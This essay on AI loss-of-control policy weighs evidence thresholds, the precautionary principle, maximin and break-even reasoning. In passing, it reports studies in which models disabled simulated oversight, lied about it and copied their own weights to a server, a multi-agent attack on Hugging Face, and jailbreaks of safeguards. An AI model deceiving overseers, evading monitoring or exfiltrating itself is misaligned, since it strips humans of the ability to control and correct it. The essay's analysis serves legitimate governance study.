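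The US blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models after officials reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic complied but said the rationale was wrong. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing national security concerns (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, wrote that the department had never explained the restrictions.

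A bypass would be evidence that people could misuse the models, but not that the models might escape human control. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the method works, what information it gives access to and how quickly the company can block it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks for its ASL-3 protections and that no classifier is perfect, so a bypass alone can't distinguish these two models from others.

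Without the evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the order was a sensible precaution or a false alarm, or whether the models were any safer 18 days later. Other companies also can't tell what would lead the government to withdraw their models. If the trigger had been published, they could have tested for it before release.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Every trigger for precautions will sometimes go off for a harmless model or fail to go off for a dangerous one. Suppose a company releases 20 models, two of which are dangerous. A sensitive trigger leads the company to take precautions for both dangerous models and six harmless ones, while a less sensitive trigger leads it to take precautions for only one of the dangerous models and none of the harmless ones.

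If protection costs $10 million per model, the sensitive trigger costs $70 million more. That is worth paying if missing a dangerous model would cause more than $70 million of harm on average. If the trigger instead requires cancelling a $2 billion product, the extra cost is $14 billion. A test result that justifies filters may therefore be far too weak to justify a cancellation. Companies can require cheap precautions early and save expensive ones for stronger evidence.

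This reasoning works poorly for an irreversible loss of control. Stix and colleagues put the cost of human extinction at more than $500 trillion, so a precaution that costs $5 billion pays for itself if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. Testers would need about 300,000 relevant trials without a failure to rule out a probability that small by counting, and nobody can run even one trial of the whole event. A rule that required the precaution whenever a company could not rule out such a risk would therefore apply to every capable model, and would no longer help the company distinguish between them.

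A usable trigger must depend on something tests can show, such as whether agents can hide from a monitoring system. Models will then differ in their results, but the company still has to judge how closely the test relates to a disaster.

False alarms can also make people less willing to respond to the next warning. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions of loss of control will lead to "crying wolf" over minor events and make people skeptical of the larger danger. Missed alarms do less damage to a trigger's reputation, at least at first, because a dangerous model may cause no visible harm for months. Customers complain at once when a company's filters block harmless questions, but the company doesn't hear about the attacks its filters have prevented. Over time, it could respond to this uneven feedback by making its triggers less sensitive, even if they had been set correctly.

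### Who sets the threshold

Under the companies' own frameworks, the people who choose the threshold work for the business that would lose money by crossing it. The main argument for accepting this, given in GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), is that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. Thresholds also need revising as tests become too easy and researchers learn more about the risks. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or loosens the threshold so that the company can release its next product.

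The essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* made this criticism in the month Anthropic activated ASL-3. At the time, the company's policy was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and no longer promised to hold back if competitors pressed ahead. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if the others continue. But if every company adopts them, the least careful one can lead the others to weaken their thresholds.

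Under SB 53, a large developer that violates its own published framework can face a civil penalty, which California's attorney general enforces (LegiScan's *CA SB53*). The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

Outside evaluators can check whether a company applies its thresholds honestly, but they depend on the company for access. Anthropic plans to give several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

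In November 2026, California's government proposed taking some of these decisions away from companies. Under the recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and use. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. To enforce that limit, officials would need to measure how much of the work AI is doing. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent is one attempt at this, but it relies on ratings from the company's own models.

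## The dispute over how much evidence action requires

A government that can shut a model down still has to decide how much evidence it needs before doing so. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can lock in measures that do not work, they write, but "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable" to serious harm. The dilemma arises because AI models improve within months, while research on their effects takes longer.

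The report's chapter on loss of control shows how quickly evidence can become outdated. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025 and concluded that current systems could not yet cause an irreversible loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. In July, five months after the report came out, hundreds of agents worked together for days to attack Hugging Face. The attack fell far short of an irreversible loss of control, so the conclusion may still have been right then, but agents' difficulty with long tasks had become a weaker reason for it.

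An earlier edition described the danger of waiting more strongly. According to a passage reproduced in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a sudden jump in AI's abilities could "even make mitigation impossible" for a society that had waited. This matters a lot for loss of control, which could be irreversible, whereas a government can repeal an unnecessary rule, though perhaps slowly.

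### The case for strong evidence before costly rules

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide whether to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. That month, 17 researchers argued in a joint statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), that the evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good.

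The researchers' best argument is that a government will probably protect against the wrong thing if it misunderstands a danger. Britain's pandemic plans failed this way because they prepared the country for influenza, not a coronavirus. The researchers also noted that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in American and European rules. That objection has held up well, since Anthropic has trained some of its leading models with less computing than California's threshold.

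Bommasani and colleagues expected much more powerful and risky models soon. They recommended an early warning system, with laboratory tests before release and monitoring afterwards, rather than waiting for a disaster. They also proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible developments, such as a specific new capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a development is could still agree in advance on what to do if it happens.

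The statement is hard to apply to loss of control. It does not define a highly committal policy or specify how high the standard should be. It also recommends measuring marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond existing technologies such as search engines. Researchers can do this for biological weapons by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Loss of control has no such baseline, so the marginal risk is the whole risk and is just as hard to measure.

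Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) were that the bill ignored smaller models, which might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. The message is often remembered as a demand for evidence, and he did write that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but he also agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had argued more directly from missing evidence, writing in an open letter that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

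When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he would work with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of leading models, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li was also one of the 17 signatories. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended policies that would speed up research as well as respond to it. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which imposed disclosure duties. By November 2026, although no AI catastrophe had happened since the veto, his government was proposing mandatory testing and emergency shutdowns.

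### Rules that produce evidence

A government that demands strong evidence before it makes rules may never get that evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many work for or receive money from the companies that rules would affect.

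Unprecedented harms are the extreme case, because the record looks good until the first disaster. Casper and colleagues point out that the Space Shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986, and that this success made engineers less attentive to warnings. At 95 percent confidence, nine safe flights rule out only failure rates above 28 percent. The engineers would have learned much more from the warnings than from the flight record.

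To get around the problem, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Uncertainty about whether an ingredient is harmful can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is also a good reason to require a label.

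They list 15 policies of this second kind. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, report serious incidents, let outsiders assess the risks and document how they would shut a model down. By the researchers' count, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, and Britain and the United States had one each. California has since adopted some of the policies.

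The case for making such documentation compulsory is that, when it is voluntary, a company that looks for dangers and records them can end up worse off in court than one that never looks. An engineer's email about a dangerous design may give a future opponent the evidence to win a lawsuit, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about such messages. If every developer has to document its risks, and courts can compare developers' documents, careless companies lose their advantage.

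Developers may object that the paperwork is a burden and will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. They add that lawmakers who go further because of the documents would be acting on evidence, as supporters of evidence-based policy want. A more serious weakness is that paperwork does not stop an agent. A company can also comply by submitting a vague assessment, and if dangerous abilities appear suddenly, the evidence may come too late.

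Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. They found that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement had business affiliations that it did not list. A later version acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but did not name them. The omissions are a reason to examine the statement's argument closely, but they do not refute it. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because much of the evidence about an irreversible loss of control is missing, whereas the tobacco industry was casting doubt on evidence that existed. By the mid-1960s, researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in large groups of people.

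The two sides disagree less about reporting and testing than about restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues also want a registry, more disclosure and incident reports. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asked policymakers for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from leading developers. Governments could also protect outside researchers who test a model's safeguards in good faith. Such tests often break a company's terms of service, so a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may lose access to the model or face legal action.

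### Resilience instead of restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. They would rather prepare society to withstand harm than restrict AI based on those estimates. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments can't weigh the costs and benefits of restrictions either, because nobody knows whether a restriction would lower the risk or raise it. For example, if only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, one flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of products.

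They define resilience as the capacity to deal with harm, which includes limiting the damage and recovering from it. Many of their proposals are "no regret" policies that should help whatever AI turns out to be like, such as early warning systems, reporting of harmful events, whistleblower protections and better defenses against cyberattacks. A government can adopt these without deciding whether the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent or practically zero.

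*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, calls an intervention extraordinary if it responds to harm that has not happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. It argues that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. The American order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 would probably count as highly extraordinary, since officials acted on their own authority and never explained the restrictions.

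Narayanan and Kapoor support their caution with the history of encryption. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals could use it. It later lifted most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also expect restrictions on AI to gain little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

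Much of this argument concerns misuse, and it is weaker for loss of control. Restricting a developer because a criminal misuses its model burdens someone other than the criminal, but if agents escape from the company that trained them and runs them, that company is responsible. Resilience also depends on recovery, so backups and stronger networks would help with an escape that people can contain but couldn't repair a loss that is irreversible by definition.

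Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience policies such as open model releases and more competition might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if anyone builds one. They still recommend using these policies cautiously, and being ready to change course, because they think such an AI is unlikely. Their recommendation therefore depends on a judgment about probability, though they don't give a number.

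The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that governments can classify some risks as "speculative" and give them low priority. NIST did something similar when it left speculative risks out of its generative AI profile. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of the essay suggested a fairer test, asking whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

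### The precautionary principle in European law

Under the precautionary principle, a tested part of European law, authorities may act against a possible danger before science has established how large it is. In a February 2000 communication, the European Commission said that authorities should first identify a possible harm and evaluate the science as fully as they can. If serious uncertainty remains, they may take measures that are proportionate and consistent with how they treat similar risks.

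The Commission also expects authorities to compare the benefits and costs of acting and not acting, and to review measures as new data arrive. Authorities may require the producer to supply the missing evidence. The precautionary principle therefore allows provisional measures while research continues, which partly avoids the evidence dilemma.

The leading court case concerned the antibiotic virginiamycin. Farmers added it to feed to make animals grow faster, and scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Related drugs that doctors needed for serious infections could then stop working. In December 1998, the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in case T-13/99, arguing that nobody had shown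 the feared harm was real.

The court upheld the ban in September 2002. It ruled that authorities may act before a risk becomes fully apparent, but not on a purely hypothetical risk based on "mere conjecture". The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they do not prove it. The evidence included an experiment on live rats in which bacteria passed on their resistance. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate danger, but the court allowed the Council to depart from that advice because the Council had given reasons based on other scientific evidence.

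### Evidence on loss of control that might pass the test

The *Pfizer* judgment sets the minimum evidence authorities need to act under European law. It does not require them to act once they have that evidence, and a court would also ask whether the measure was proportionate. The table gives a rough guess at how a court might treat different kinds of evidence on loss of control.

| Evidence | Likely value under the *Pfizer* test |
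|---|---|
| A detailed story about a future AI takeover, without tests | Close to conjecture |
| An average probability from a survey of experts | Weak alone, because others can't easily check the reasons |
| Laboratory tests in which models switch off simulated monitoring | Scientific support for the early steps |
| Real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face | Stronger support for the early steps, because the controls were real |

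Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory results of the third kind. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then lied about it. In at least one study, a model copied files presented to it as its own weights to a new server. These settings were artificial, but so was the experiment on rats, and the court did not require evidence that a patient had fallen sick.

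The feed case and loss of control differ most in their last steps. Doctors already knew from other antibiotics that resistant bacteria can make infections untreatable, so only the path from farm to hospital was uncertain. Nobody has seen anything like the last step of an irreversible loss of control. Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to determine whether the abilities and tendencies of today's AI systems would lead to a loss of control, or at what point governments should require safeguards.

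The existing evidence would therefore probably support limits on agents' access to critical systems, or a duty to monitor agents, because tests and incidents show that agents can get around controls. A court would find it harder to uphold a complete ban on developing advanced models, because a ban would cost far more and the case for it depends more on the step that nobody has observed.

### Maximin

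Some legal scholars think governments should follow a different decision rule, called maximin, when a possible disaster is large enough. Under maximin, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson (2024) defends this approach in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* for technologies that carry a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe when nobody can calculate the risk precisely.

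Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent an AI disaster that would otherwise cost $1 trillion. The table gives the total loss in each case.

| Option | If the AI is harmless | If the AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $0 | $1 trillion |
| Safeguard | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The worst outcome costs $1 trillion without the safeguard and $1 billion with it, so maximin requires the safeguard. It would still require it if the safeguard cost $900 billion or the chance that the AI was dangerous were one in a trillion. Few people would agree in those cases, which is why Tokson requires the risk to be nontrivial. But a government needs at least a rough idea of a risk's probability to decide that it is nontrivial, so the rule does not avoid the problem of missing data.

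Tokson meets his own condition partly by citing a survey in which he says a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 percent or more. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the largest of its time, the share was between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, so it was a majority only at the top of that range. He also points to precedents for separate steps, such as AI systems that have misbehaved and species that people have driven to extinction. These precedents make the risk harder to dismiss as trivial, but they don't show how large a risk must be before it stops being trivial.

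The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that precautions carry risks too. A country that bans nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution. A precautionary principle that requires governments to avoid every serious risk would forbid both the nuclear plant and the ban. A pause in AI development could similarly delay a medical discovery or give the lead to a less careful developer.

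One reply is to limit the rule to catastrophes, and Sunstein himself has defended a narrower principle that considers the costs and risks of the precaution. Delaying medicines could lead to many deaths, but it would not end human control over the future. The narrower rule works well when the precaution's worst case is clearly milder than the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, as with a requirement to monitor agents. It does not clearly favor or oppose a worldwide ban, because countries might have to use force to uphold the ban, which could start a war.

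### The break-even probability

An alternative to maximin is to ask how much a precaution would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. It pays for itself on average if

reduction in probability × loss > cost

For a measure that costs $1 billion and could prevent a $1 trillion loss, the break-even reduction is

$1 billion / $1 trillion = 0.001

or 0.1 percentage points. A government doesn't need to know the exact probability of the disaster. It only needs to know whether the measure would remove more than 0.1 points of it.

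The measure may remove only a small part of the risk. If it would stop every disaster, it is worth taking when the risk is above 0.1 percent, but if it would stop only one in ten, the risk has to be above 1 percent. The same calculation can include Sunstein's objection. If the measure would also add 0.05 percentage points to the risk of an equally bad disaster, it has to remove more than 0.15 points from the original risk.

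The size of the loss matters just as much. If the disaster would cost $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, the break-even reduction rises from 0.1 to 1 percentage point. For human extinction, priced at $550 trillion, it falls to about two in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their 2024 essay that this kind of reasoning can turn into Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward or punishment should outweigh everything else. If the loss were infinite, any measure that reduced the risk at all would be worth any price.

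Even with a finite loss, two contradictory proposals to prevent extinction can both appear to pass. The calculation is still useful for comparing measures by how much risk each removes per dollar, but it can't show that a particular measure removes any risk.

### When a bound is enough

A range of estimates can settle a decision if the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point. Suppose credible experts disagree about how much any of three measures would reduce the probability of a $1 trillion disaster, with estimates running from 0.02 to 0.5 percentage points.

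| Cost of the measure | Break-even reduction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.005 points | Adopt, because even the lowest estimate is above break-even |
| $1 billion | 0.1 points | Unclear, because the estimates fall on both sides |
| $20 billion | 2 points | Reject, because even the highest estimate is below break-even |

The experts could disagree about the cheap measure's exact effect without changing the decision. A lower bound on the risk reduction is enough to justify the cheap measure, and an upper bound is enough to reject the expensive one. Risk models often produce lower bounds on risk, so they can help justify cheap precautions if someone can also estimate how much of the modeled risk a precaution would remove.

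A record without disasters puts an upper bound on how often they occur, which can help justify rejecting expensive measures, but three years without an irreversible loss of control is too short a record to rule out any of them.

### When more evidence is worth buying

More evidence is valuable when estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, as they do for the $1 billion measure. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that the measure would reduce the risk by 0.02 points or by 0.5 points. The reduction would be worth $200 million in the first case and $5 billion in the second. The average is $2.6 billion, so adopting the measure now has an expected net gain of $1.6 billion.

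Suppose a study could reveal which case is true. The government would then adopt the measure only in the second case, for a gain of $4 billion. This would raise its expected gain to $2 billion, so the study is worth up to $400 million if the answer comes immediately.

If the answer takes time, part of that value disappears. Assume that the measure's benefits are spread evenly over ten years and that the government must pay the full $1 billion at the start, whenever it adopts the measure. After a one-year wait, the expected gain is

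0.5 × ($4.5 billion − $1 billion) = $1.75 billion

which is still better than acting now, provided the study costs less than $150 million. After a three-year wait it is only $1.25 billion. In this example, even a free study justifies waiting only if it takes less than about 19 months.

The government can often do better by acting and studying at the same time. If it can pay for a measure year by year and drop it later, it can adopt the measure now, study it for a year and keep it only if it works. The expected gain is $1.96 billion, compared with $1.8 billion if it waits a year before adopting the measure. The Commission's provisional measures are based on the same reasoning. This approach doesn't work for measures that are hard to reverse, which is the strongest reason to demand better evidence before adopting them.

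The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* suggests that policymakers ask whether evidence is likely to arrive before a risk is "locked in", and whether they can speed up its collection. No study can observe the final step of an irreversible loss of control in time to act on it, but researchers can test how often agents get past a monitoring system, how quickly a company notices and whether it can shut down all the agents. The results could move a safeguard's estimated benefit above or below the break-even point.

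Another survey about extinction would probably be less useful, because months of discussion in the 2022 tournament hardly narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. A government should not delay a decision to wait for a survey that would leave it with the same range of estimates, some above the break-even point and some below.
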